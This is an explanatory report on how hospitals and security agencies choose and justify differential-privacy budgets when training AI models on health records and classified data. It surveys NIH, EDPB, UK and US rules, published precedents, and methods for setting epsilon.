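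In a draft policy from December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed requiring controlled access for genomic data, personal health data, images of the face or head, and several other kinds of data from the research it supports. Researchers could share these openly only if federal law or an international agreement provided for it, or if participants had explicitly consented and the institution judged the risk very low. The draft would allow an expert to de-identify genomic datasets as an alternative to removing all 18 identifiers, but the datasets would still require controlled access. An expert finding that releases a hospital's records from HIPAA's restrictions would therefore not be enough to allow open sharing of genomic data. The consultation closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH has since published the responses as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

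DNA warrants this caution partly because anyone with a person's DNA profile can look for that person in other datasets, as Homer's attack showed. National security is another motive, and the draft cites a US rule meant to keep bulk sensitive data about Americans away from "countries of concern". DP is little help there, because a model trained with DP still reveals what it has learned about Americans as a group.

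The result is inconsistent, though. The draft lists genomic summary results, such as how often each genetic variant occurs in a study, as data that typically may not need controls. NIH removed many of these results from public view in 2008 because Homer's method attacks such averages, then reopened most of them a decade later. In a small study, exact frequencies could reveal more about who took part than a generative model with ε = 0.1, yet the frequencies would be much easier to publish.

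NIH is also considering a wider role for imputation servers. A researcher uploads a partial set of genetic markers, and the server fills in the gaps using a reference panel of other people's DNA, which never leaves the server. The main existing server encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days. In its draft, NIH asks whether approved users should be able to run more of these servers, provided that a federal agency funds or operates them and that they resist attacks on the panel. It also asks which privacy technologies could help. DP could be one, but each result the server returned would then use up some of the panel's privacy budget.

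### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

A hospital in the EU has more to gain from a convincing privacy guarantee because the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information, and a trained model can count as anonymous. Jambert and De Cicco (2025), in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, write that "the bar is high" for this. They work for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. They also write that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but properly anonymised it before use, the earlier breach should not affect its later operation, although authorities can still act against the training itself.

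The EDPB (2024) set out the test in Opinion 28/2024. For every person in the training data, the chance that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or others, including people who were never supposed to have the model, are reasonably likely to use.

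The opinion lists DP among the privacy techniques that authorities should look for. It doesn't specify an ε, and a model can be anonymous without DP, while using DP doesn't guarantee that it is. Still, DP suits the opinion's test. The test applies to every person, so a low average attack rate isn't enough when a few patients are highly exposed, as they were in Knolle's experiments. A DP guarantee limits the risk for every record. Authorities must also consider someone with direct access to the model, so a filter that blocks sensitive answers can't make it anonymous. DP-SGD still offers protection in that case because its noise affects the weights themselves.

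The EDPB also warns that withstanding well-known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. A privacy proof is most useful here because it also covers untested attacks, but only if ε is small enough to meaningfully limit what an attacker could learn. At ε = 8, the basic guarantee puts almost no limit on membership inference, so a hospital would need either a tighter bound calculated from the noise it actually used or extensive testing.

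Authorities should ideally also see documentation of the threat model, who tested the model and how, and the ratio of training data to parameters. (The leaky family-practice model had far less training data per parameter than Imperial's.) If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the hospital has failed to meet its obligations, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

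An authority may also accept different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and one that anyone can download. The same ε could therefore be acceptable inside a hospital but too large for a public release.

### A draft test that resembles DP

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which would update advice from 2014. The consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a unique record, link the data to other data about the same person, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about someone from it. Data that fails any of these three criteria needs further analysis and may still be anonymous.

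Models don't usually contain separate records, so the inference criterion matters most for them. According to the EDPB, one way to check it is to produce the output twice, once from the full data and once without the person's records. An inference that works only with the person's records included depends on them, while one that works equally well both times comes from the population at large and doesn't count. A footnote calls the two datasets D and D′, as in the definition of DP. A hospital could therefore present its DP proof as direct evidence on this criterion. The smoker's X-ray and the warfarin patient are also treated the same way under the draft and DP, because neither counts a general medical pattern as a disclosure about one person.

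The draft helps with choosing a privacy unit because it defines a "record" as everything in the data that is known to relate to one individual. D′ leaves out that whole record, so an ε per scan or per note doesn't answer the EDPB's question unless each patient contributed only one scan or note. For example, the German X-ray study's per-image budget would have to be converted into a larger per-patient budget. Under the draft, one piece of information can also belong to several people's records, which ordinary patient-level DP doesn't account for.

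The draft doesn't translate the comparison into a budget. A second footnote comes closest, stating that an inference should count against anonymity only if it produces a significantly different belief "on which an action could turn". Based on the earlier belief table, an insurer with a 1% suspicion could not learn enough at ε = 1 to justify doing much, but at ε = 3 it might learn enough to question the customer.

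The EDPB's draft also cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change. Ziller's team had argued for looser budgets partly because some attackers would have little reason to attack the model. The draft lists rogue employees, relatives, neighbours and foreign intelligence agencies among the people who might matter, depending on the case. Contracts can supplement technical protection but don't count as a legal prohibition. AI agents will probably make attacks cheaper.

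Under the draft, an attack can succeed by exposing a single person, which is a stricter test than any based on average accuracy. But the attacker has to know when the attack has worked. In one example, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff and gets one right but can't tell which, and the EDPB doesn't count this as a violation. An attack that identified one patient in 1,000 with certainty would count.

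All this could change if the EU redefined personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included amending the GDPR so that information isn't personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person. The member states announced their position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they chose to keep the existing definition, with negotiations still to come. The EU's top court has already moved some way in the Commission's direction by holding that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A hospital choosing a budget now should plan for the existing definition and assess each recipient separately.

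### Keeping the model inside

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, will let researchers apply to a national body for access to health records for purposes that include training AI. Most of its rules on research apply from March 2029. Much of the planned system relies on restricting how researchers use the data rather than on adding noise. They will work in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that controls and logs what they do, and they may download only non-personal data.

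The regulation doesn't prescribe DP or an ε for this, but a researcher who wants to take a trained model's weights out of the environment has to show that they aren't personal data under the EDPB's test. A model can train without noise inside the environment, so the privacy budget applies to what leaves it.

UK law has a similar idea of anonymity. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, accepts in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies that DP output can be anonymous if enough noise is added, but it doesn't specify a sufficient ε. The regulator's general test for anonymity uses a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who uses public sources and ordinary investigative methods but isn't assumed to have specialist skills. A DP proof assumes a far stronger attacker, so a hospital might pass the regulator's test with a moderate budget. For genomic data,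 the government again emphasises who gets access. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets expectations for making such data available to approved users.

Foresight is the best-known British example of a model trained in a closed environment. Researchers in London trained this generative model on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England to predict what would happen next in a patient's medical history. The data and the model stayed inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where only approved researchers could use them, for work related to Covid-19.

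In mid-2025, NHS England paused the project after the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected. Family doctors had supplied records for pandemic research, and their representatives said they hadn't known that the records would be used to train an AI model. The dispute was about permission rather than a leak, so a smaller ε would not have prevented it. The EDPB says in its draft that, under EU law, anonymising data is itself a use of personal data and needs a legal basis, plus an exemption for sensitive data such as health records. A hospital therefore can't justify training a model on the grounds that the finished model protects privacy.

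DP also reduces accuracy least when the dataset is national. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model trained on 57 million people would have about 250 times less noise in each average than one trained on Imperial's 228,508 patients, for the same ε and number of steps. The predictions of McKenna and colleagues suggest the model would still have to be tiny by the standards of modern language models. But Imperial's model was less than half the size they thought worthwhile for 100 million people at ε = 1, so a useful national model with a strict privacy budget seems possible.

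### A health ministry that published its epsilon

Unlike NHS England, Israel's Ministry of Health put data online for anyone to use. In February 2024, it released a dataset based on the national registry of live births for 2014. Shlomi Hod and Ran Canetti, who designed the release with the ministry and outside stakeholders, explained the method in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024). The budget was ε = 9.98, and the protected unit was one birth record, which describes both the mother and the baby.

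The public file contains artificial birth records, which the software generated by measuring relationships between small groups of columns and adding noise to those measurements. The privacy budget also covered related work, including trying different settings and checking the result against the ministry's acceptance criteria. Counting this work is better practice than reporting only the ε of the chosen version.

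At ε = 9.98, the basic formula gives only a weak guarantee. It would allow someone who saw a 50% chance that a certain mother had given birth prematurely to become almost certain. The file may still not reveal this, because software that learns noisy relationships between a few columns can memorise much less about a mother than a language model trained on her notes. Being in the registry reveals only that she gave birth in Israel that year. These protections come from the design and the kind of data, so the release is a poor precedent for using ε = 10 on clinical text or the records of an HIV clinic's patients.

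Publishing the number was still valuable because outsiders can use it to calculate how strong the guarantee is, which they cannot do if an organisation only describes its data as anonymous.

### What the rules reward

On balance, the law pushes hospitals towards controlled access more than towards small privacy budgets. A hospital that accepts a large loss of accuracy to reach ε = 1 does not automatically get approval. Putting an accurate model behind a login immediately reduces the number of plausible attackers, which counts in the hospital's favour under both HIPAA and the GDPR. NIH goes further and allows generative models to be shared only with access controls.

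Restricting access to a model is often better for patients than adding noise and publishing it. Noise is certain to make a tumour detector less accurate, while careful access control may prevent attacks altogether without that loss. The hospital can also withdraw a closed model if someone finds a new attack, which is harder once the model has been published.

But the people with access may be the ones who know most about the patients. A login on the family-practice model would keep strangers out, but the practice's own billing clerk would have both the login and the appointment details that made the model leak. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute that holds a table of diagnoses in a secure system assumes the table could eventually leak. It can still argue that the people likely to obtain the table won't know who is in it, partly because its own staff never treated the patients.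 A hospital that lets its doctors query a model can't make that argument.

Access control also depends on the custodian continuing to enforce it. Someone can steal the weights, or a later management can decide to sell them, and a model trained without noise then has no protection left. A strict DP guarantee still holds in either case, but it doesn't help people who object to the training itself.

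Many hospitals would do best to use both a secure environment and differential privacy (DP), and to set ε according to where the model will be used. Researchers could train without noise inside the secure environment for internal use, then train a separate model with patient-level DP for release. They should not use the noise-free runs to choose the released model's settings, because the reported ε wouldn't cover that search. They can instead choose the settings on public data, or count the search against the privacy budget as Hod and Canetti did.

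## Training on classified and other security data

Classification is a stricter version of the access control that health-data law favours. A government decides who may see a document, checks their backgrounds first, and can prosecute anyone who passes it on. DW lists the three main levels in the United States as confidential, secret and top secret. If a model trained on top secret reports reaches only people with top secret clearance, an agency may see little reason to add noise. Noise matters more when the model will be shared more widely than its training data was, perhaps with a contractor or an allied army, or installed on a drone that an enemy might shoot down and take apart.

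### Files about people and operational secrets

Security bodies hold a lot of ordinary personal data, such as personnel files, travel records, fingerprints and phone locations. DP suits much of it for the same reasons it suits medical records. Each file is mostly about one person, there may be millions of files, and the model usually has to learn only what many people have in common. For example, a personnel office does not need a model that memorizes any one applicant's details to predict which clearance applications will take longest.

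Some security tasks are less suited to private training. Suppose an agency has a million personnel files, 20 of which belong to known spies, and wants a model that spots others. If each file enters a batch with probability 0.01, about four batches in five contain no spies. The model will learn what ordinary employees' files look like but very little about spies, a more extreme version of the problem with the rare lung disease.

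Face recognition for a watch list conflicts with DP more directly, because the system must retain information about each person on the list. The agency can train the general face-matching model with DP and keep the list in a separate database with its own access controls.

Many reports may repeat the same operational secret, such as the range of a radar, the date of a raid or the existence of a source in a foreign ministry, so a per-record budget guarantees it little protection. A more basic difficulty is that analysts often want the model to supply such facts. A hospital loses nothing if its diagnostic model retains no details of individual patients, but an intelligence agency may train an assistant on its own reports precisely so that it can answer questions about their contents.

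Anyone who can query a model that has learned a fact may be able to extract it, but noise that stops the model from learning the fact defeats part of the purpose of training. In Ramesh's experiment, the small language model learned none of the invented facts at ε = 13 or below, so neither attackers nor users could get them from it.

DP can still help when an agency wants a model to learn a skill from secret data but doesn't need it to learn the details of individual records. A model might learn the format of an intelligence summary, or how to recognise a type of vehicle in satellite images, without depending much on any one report or image. But the skill itself may be secret, and a privacy budget set per report or per image does not hide it. For example, a model that reliably finds camouflaged missile launchers reveals that the agency's satellites can see through the camouflage.

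### What a foreign intelligence service may already hold

An attacker who already has almost every training record is much less far-fetched for government personnel data than for a general hospital's X-rays. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which ran background checks for most federal agencies, disclosed that hackers had stolen investigation records on about 21.5 million people. The forms behind those records cover relatives, foreign contacts, debts and mental health treatment. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, and US officials suspected the Chinese government. The same year, Anthem, a health insurer, disclosed the theft of records on almost 79 million people.

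A spy service that holds 21.5 million background checks may want to know which of the people in them did a particular job, and it can learn this by confirming whose records were in a model's training set. Because the service already has the contents of the files, that confirmation may be the most valuable information the model could leak. Ziller's team, by contrast, had argued that someone who already has a patient's scan gains little from confirming that it was in the training data.

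Suppose an agency trains a model on the personnel files of 2,000 officers who have worked undercover, and a foreign service obtains the model. The service has 20 million stolen files and tests whether each person in them was in the training data. If it accepts one false alarm per 10,000 people, its list of suspected officers will contain about 2,000 wrong names. Ignoring δ, the list can include on average at most about 0.5 real officers at ε = 1, 4 at ε = 3 and 600 at ε = 8. For a single release with Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁵, a tighter calculation lowers the limit at ε = 8 to about 40.

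An insurer could do little with a list of 2,040 names of which only 40 are correct. An intelligence service can compare the names with hotel bookings, border photographs and phone records, and may well find many of the 40. It can also act on much weaker suspicion than a court or an employer could. A Federal Register notice (2025) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists what hostile governments might do with Americans' personal data, including blackmail, espionage and intimidating activists and journalists, none of which requires certainty about the target.

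State attackers can also spend years collecting every version of a model that the agency releases, and the privacy loss from those versions adds up.

An intelligence service that can steal a model from a classified network may also be able to steal the training files, in which case the noise protects nobody. This is a good objection to giving up accuracy to defend against such an attacker. I would not expect noise to add much protection for a model stored beside its training data.

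 It adds more when the model leaves that network and the files stay behind.

### Classifying the output instead of adding noise

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. It is partly for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) presents DP as one of several privacy techniques, alongside masking personal details and federated learning. The agencies note that DP needs a budget chosen in advance and that protecting the training data from membership inference can reduce accuracy, but they do not suggest a value of ε there. A table of safeguards recommends DP only "when appropriate and possible".

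In the same guidance, the agencies also say that an organisation should generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, "rather than creating a separate set of guardrails". This advice may matter more to anyone setting a privacy budget.

Suppose a defence ministry trains a model on top secret reports and treats all of the model's output as top secret. Anyone allowed to read an answer is then already cleared for the reports, and any text the model copies from them keeps its original classification. The ministry could follow this rule without adding noise during training, so classification takes the place of a privacy budget.

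This works only if "input" includes the training data, which the guidance doesn't specify. A reader could take the word to mean only the user's question and any attached documents. An unclassified question would then get an answer labelled unclassified, even from a model that had memorised secrets. An agency should therefore consider the classification level of the training data whenever it labels an answer.

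Under this rule, if 1% of a model's training text is top secret, every answer becomes top secret, even a summary of a newspaper article. Someone with the right authority then has to review the summary before a colleague with lower clearance can read it. Training a model on more kinds of data therefore reduces the number of people who can use it freely.

Access also depends on more than clearance. A person with top secret clearance is supposed to see only what their job requires, and agencies keep their most sensitive programmes in separate compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. A model trained on data from ten compartments could reveal material from one to a reader approved only for another, even if both are at the same classification level. If agencies applied the access rules strictly, only people approved for all ten could use the model, and there may be very few of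 them.

A classification label also does not stop a thief or a disloyal employee from taking a model. Edward Snowden had clearance when he took the NSA files he leaked in 2013. A model can hold what it retained from millions of reports in one file, which may be easier to carry out than the reports. DP would limit what that file reveals about any one record, so an agency could still use DP as a second safeguard for data about people.

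### The US rule on bulk personal data

Companies hold much of the personal data that foreign governments want. Under a 2024 executive order, a US Justice Department rule limits business deals that would give "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data or to government-related data. Some vendor, employment and investment agreements can go ahead if the US company meets conditions in CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025).

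CISA's text mentions DP once, as an example of a privacy-enhancing technology. A company may "inject sufficient noise" into its processing to prevent anyone from reconstructing the original data. The text gives no ε, δ or privacy unit. It makes technologies like DP one option in a combination that can also include encryption, data masking and denying access, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes them as something companies must implement.

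The combination has to "fully and effectively prevent access" to data that is identifiable, linkable, or readable with commonly available technology. Some companies asked CISA what would count as sufficient. According to the Federal Register notice, CISA replied that no single solution fits such varied deals, and that sufficiency is a compliance matter on which the attorney general can issue guidance. Each company must assess the risk itself and should review its assessment annually. It doesn't have to write the assessment down or show it to the government, so outsiders may never learn which ε it chose or why.

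Taken literally, a ban on reconstruction would allow fairly large budgets for detailed records, because an ε that guarantees almost nothing about membership can still make a scan very hard to recover, as the imaging experiments showed. But CISA also bars the company from revealing information that someone could reasonably use to reconstruct the data by linking it with other datasets. A recipient who already has most of a person's file needs to recover only the missing piece. That piece may be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the person has a security clearance, and only a small ε gives much of a guarantee for facts like that.

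The requirements are narrower than DP in one respect. A company that relies on masking or aggregation must consider other datasets that the recipient, or an organisation linked to it, is "known to hold", but the company is unlikely to know what data a foreign intelligence service has stolen. A DP guarantee holds regardless of what other data the attacker has.

Adding noise doesn't exempt data from the Justice Department's rule, either. The rule covers a deal even if the company has encrypted or anonymised the data first, so noise can only help the deal meet the conditions for going ahead. The GDPR, by contrast, doesn't apply to data that a hospital has made anonymous. CISA's text deals with data and doesn't discuss trained models, but a model that can reproduce its training records would be hard to reconcile with the ban on revealing them.

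If the chosen combination of safeguards fails, CISA will treat that combination as invalid for protecting data in future. This gives a company a reason to prefer a proof that its safeguards work over a record of attacks that failed against them, because a failure that shows the safeguards don't work also leaks the data.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, using a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials intended to begin with unclassified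 material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed.

Until then, the companies' models could read classified documents but not learn from them. Training on them makes access control harder. When a model only reads documents, software can check the user's clearance before passing each one to the model. After training, what the model has learned from thousands of reports is spread across its weights, and no simple check can separate out the parts a given user is allowed to see.

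Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* cites a concern from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. If the whole department used one model, staff without the right clearance could receive information they weren't supposed to have. Mehta is less concerned about secrets reaching the public, since the models would be for military use only. According to Engadget, the plan is attractive because such a model could give more detailed answers about situations resembling past events that were never made public. The details that make those answers useful could also reach the wrong unit.

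A per-document budget would not resolve this, because it would blur rare details that analysts want while guaranteeing little for a fact that dozens of reports repeat. The secret-protection method from Ganesh's team is closer to what the Pentagon would need, but someone must list the secrets and find every document that contains them. Training a separate model for each classification level and compartment is simpler, though each model would learn from less data. The Pentagon could also train only on material that every user may see and let the model look up the rest, checking the user's clearance each time.

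Since March, public news has mostly covered the use of models on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reached agreements in May with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, covering networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September the military had moved about 90% of its classified work with Anthropic's models to other suppliers, after a dispute over limits on the models' use. Neither article reports that training on classified data has begun.

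In October, the Pentagon launched a pilot that uses AI to help manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the memo behind it, outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction". Better labels would help with training, because separate models for each classification level are only as safe as the sorting of documents between them. If software marks a top secret report as secret, a model trained on secret data will learn from it, and everyone with secret clearance may be able to query that model.

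None of these accounts of the plan and its aftermath mentions DP. That is weak evidence about what the Pentagon intends, because news reports rarely include such detail and the safeguards may be classified.

### Lower clearances for private outputs

*Position* (Khanna, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed public argument for using DP on classified data. All five authors work for Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor. The firm staffs classified projects and would benefit if more of its employees could work on them. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

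One paper proposes differential privacy (DP) as a way to ease the shortage of people with high clearances. When an agency builds a model on top secret data, everyone involved needs top secret clearance, including the people who label the data, the engineers who deploy the model and its eventual users. Even those who never see the raw data need clearance, because they might be able to reverse-engineer it from what they handle. Agencies sometimes abandon projects because they can't find enough cleared staff. If cleared specialists produced the statistics or the model with enough DP noise, the paper argues, software engineers and deployment staff could work with the result at a lower clearance level.

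The idea has merit because an engineer with secret clearance has already passed a background check, which makes the risk much smaller than with a public release. The agency would also be weighing a small, calculable leak against never building a useful system. But Khanna and colleagues don't say what ε would be small enough, and they report no experiment. They describe the DP guarantee as one that "cannot be attacked", which is true of the mathematics but doesn't show that the data are well protected when ε is large.

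The main weakness of differential privacy for this data is that it doesn't hide facts repeated across many records. Suppose an agency counts how many of its top secret reports mention each foreign port and adds enough noise to give every report ε = 0.5. If one port appears in 60 reports, the noise hides whether any particular report exists, but an engineer with lower clearance can still see which port the agency is watching. The soldiers' base would have stayed visible on a noisy Strava map for the same reason.

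US classification rules have long allowed officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. DP rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that single records need protecting and broad patterns are safe to release. A report's ε is therefore not a reason to lower its classification, because the guarantee covers single records and not what they reveal together.

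The proposal works better for files about people. An agency could train a model on top secret personnel records to predict staff shortages, with each person as the privacy unit and ε = 1, and let engineers with lower clearance install it. Those engineers could learn very little from the model about whether any one person was in the data. The security officer would still have to check the general patterns the model reveals, because the number of people working on a programme may be secret. The agency would also need a few people with both top secret clearance and a good knowledge of DP, who may be harder to find than the engineers they replace.

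Khanna and colleagues also suggest giving different users versions of a model with different budgets. In their example, a health agency gives doctors an accurate model with a loose budget, and gives academics and insurers a noisier one. *Accelerating differential privacy deployment in the federal government*, a later opinion article by two of the same group, McCormick and Khanna, gives outside doctors the noisier version and keeps the accurate one in a secure environment for the agency's own researchers. Which users to trust with the accurate model is evidently a matter of judgement.

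The second arrangement is safer, because doctors know the names and appointment dates that made the family-practice model leak.

Releasing two versions also gives patients a weaker guarantee than either budget alone. If the agency trains one model at ε = 8 and another at ε = 1 on the same records, the guarantee against an insurer who obtains both is only ε = 9. The ε = 1 budget protects patients from the insurer only as long as the ε = 8 model stays secure. For a simple statistic, the agency can avoid this problem by adding more noise to the accurate version instead of going back to the data. Anyone who gets both versions then learns no more than the accurate one reveals. This is rarely practical for a neural network's weights.

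### What agencies are known to do

There is very little public evidence that defence or intelligence agencies train models with DP. In 2024, Khanna and colleagues could point to only one prominent use in the federal government, the 2020 census. They attribute this to managers' lack of awareness, the difficulty of applying DP to large systems and, above all, the absence of official approval. They write that security officers prefer older methods, such as removing names, because those methods are approved, even though attacks on them are well known. Their account is based on first-hand experience of trying to persuade these officers, not on a survey.

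McCormick and Khanna explain that federal guidance encourages agencies to explore DP but doesn't explicitly approve it as a way to lower the classification of data. The joint guidance of 2025 generally advises keeping the output at the same classification level as the input. An officer who approved a lower level based on an ε would be taking a personal risk, with no official document to cite.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether any agency has gone ahead anyway. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept obtained the pages through a lawsuit, but many are heavily redacted. Fortune (2026) reports that a handful of little-known companies keep government secrets from the wrong users of language models. Some of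 these companies may use DP, but the public would have no way of knowing.

Agencies have less reason to hide a privacy budget than to hide most other things about a classified system. A DP guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training method, ε and δ, so publishing them doesn't weaken it. An agency might still keep δ secret, because a value set just below one divided by the number of records reveals roughly how many people are in the dataset.

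## Setting, checking and reporting the number

No official document specifies which ε a hospital or an intelligence agency should use. The closest is NIST's guidelines, which Near and colleagues completed in March 2025. In their draft, they warned that large values of ε may not provide meaningful privacy and said that how to set ε was an open question. They noted that many organisations had used budgets between 1 and 20, and that the protection from the larger ones depends heavily on the situation. An earlier NIST blog post described any ε below 5 as conservative, while the draft used that word only for values of 1 or less. Gary Howarth, who worked on the guidelines, said in NIST's announcement of the final version that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

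An organisation can choose a privacy budget by copying someone else's, by working back from how successful an attack it is willing to tolerate, or by weighing the expected harm against the benefit.

### Copying a precedent

Copying a published budget is quick, and easy to defend in a meeting. In *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) warn that engineers are already starting to treat the few published budgets as de facto benchmarks. They want NIST to host a public registry of budgets, which has just over 30 entries so far.

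The table shows some well-known precedents with their privacy units. The Census and Apple figures come from *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* (Desfontaines, 2021). The others come from *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) and *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024).

| System | Privacy unit | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 US Census, redistricting data | One person | about 13.6 | 10⁻⁵ |
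| VaultGemma, a language model from Google | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Google's phone keyboard, English | One device | 4.84 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Google's phone keyboard, Spanish in Mexico | One device | 11.58 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Apple's phone keyboard, new words | One user's data for one day | 16 | 0 |

VaultGemma has the smallest ε here, but its unit is a sequence, a short stretch of text, rather than a person. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. By the group privacy rule, a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times has an ε of 14. A longer document repeated as often gets even less protection because it spans more sequences.

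The keyboard budgets mostly reflect the size of Google's user base. The English and Mexican models used the same noise multiplier, so the gap between their ε values of 4.84 and 11.58 must come from how long training ran and how often each phone took part, not from a decision that Mexicans need less privacy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that larger populations generally had stronger guarantees. One of their Russian models, with about 6.6 million devices, had an ε of 5.13, while a Portuguese one, with about 0.8 million, had 9.56. A hospital with 2,000 patients would lose far more accuracy than Google did to reach either figure.

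*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction*, by Tertulino and Alencar, justifies an ε of about 13.4 by citing values of about 8 for Apple's keyboard and 17.14 for the 2020 Census. The Apple precedent doesn't transfer, because Apple states its budgets per data collection event and a phone can send more than one event a day. Desfontaines therefore lists Apple's budget for new words as 16 per user per day, which comes to 480 over a 30-day month by simple addition.

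The Census figure is just as slippery. The Census Bureau does its accounting in ρ (rho), a related measure that adds up well over many releases. The usual conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The redistricting data has ρ = 2.63, which gives an ε of 13.6 if δ is 10⁻⁵ and 18.2 if δ is 10⁻¹⁰. It is one of six 2020 Census releases on Desfontaines's list, which together have a ρ of about 55, or an ε of about 106 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Anyone who wants to copy the Census's privacy budget has to choose between these numbers first.

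Knowing that a large organisation chose a particular ε doesn't help unless you also know why. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) quotes Census Bureau researchers on how they set ε for an earlier product. Staff graphed privacy loss against accuracy, and the chosen ε was "far higher than those envisioned by the creators of differential privacy". That value reflects how much accuracy the Bureau wanted for that product.

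Tertulino and Alencar's cardiovascular study didn't use real patients' records either. They generated all 30,000 records and assigned the risk labels with fixed rules, such as a blood pressure threshold. The F1 score fell from 0.84 without DP to 0.78 with it, but real diagnoses don't follow such simple rules, so this is weak evidence about accuracy in a clinic. Tertulino and Alencar also say that budgets below 1 typically ruin deep learning, yet the German chest X-ray model had an AUROC of 84% at ε = 0.54.

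Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, show how little a budget of this size rules out. They describe a deliberately bad procedure that targets one person. If that person is in the data, the procedure publishes their record 99% of the time. If not, it publishes one of a million possible records at random. This satisfies DP at ε = 14. By the same formula, ε = 13.4 would allow a version that publishes the target's record 66% of the time. DP-SGD does nothing like this, but its protection at ε = 13.4 comes from the details of the training, which are lost when someone copies only the number.

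### Working back from an attacker

The second method starts with a particular attacker and a limit on the attacker's chance of success, then uses the attacker bounds to find the largest ε that keeps the risk within that limit. The HIPAA table uses this method, with a recipient's suspicion capped at 10%.

The calculation gives an estimate of risk that a patient representative or a security officer can debate, which is hard to do with ε alone. The estimate depends on what the attacker already believes, so an organisation should repeat the calculation for several starting beliefs.

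### Weighing harm against benefit

Hsu and colleagues put a price on the harm. Let E be the cost a person should expect from a data release that doesn't include their record, which is the cost of each bad outcome multiplied by its probability. DP, ignoring δ, lets the person's participation raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Their expected cost therefore rises to at most e^ε × E, and the extra cost is at most

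(e^ε − 1) × E

If the organisation will impose an extra expected cost of no more than B on anyone, the largest budget it can use is

ε = ln(1 + B/E)

Suppose a patient would lose $50,000 if her employer learned her diagnosis, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of this happening even without her record in the data. Her expected cost without her record, E, is then $5. Including her record adds at most $8.59 to that expected cost at ε = 1, $95 at ε = 3 and about $14,900 at ε = 8. If the added cost must be no more than $10, the largest ε is about 1.1.

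The formula requires a much smaller ε when the harm is already likely. In one of Hsu's examples, smokers worry that a health insurer will learn of their habit and charge them $1,274 more. Smoking is often visible, so they put the chance of this at 20% even if they stay out of the study, which makes E about $255. Keeping the extra cost below $10 requires an ε of about 0.04.

For studies that recruit volunteers, Hsu's team assumes the researcher has a fixed budget to pay participants for their extra risk and needs a certain accuracy. A private study needs more people but can pay each of them less. For a simple survey of film ratings, they estimate total compensation of $575 for 115 people without DP and about $40 for 20,000 people with it. The comparison depends on their guess that a study without DP would expose one participant in 500.

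A hospital usually has the data already and pays nobody. For that situation, Hsu and colleagues cap the harm per person instead. In their example, a university has records on 1,000 students, E is $12.50 and the cap is $10, so ε can be at most 0.59. No choice of ε meets both the cap and the accuracy target. But under their accuracy formula, 1,000 students are too few to meet the target even without noise. A hospital should therefore check that its model is good enough without DP before discussing the budget.

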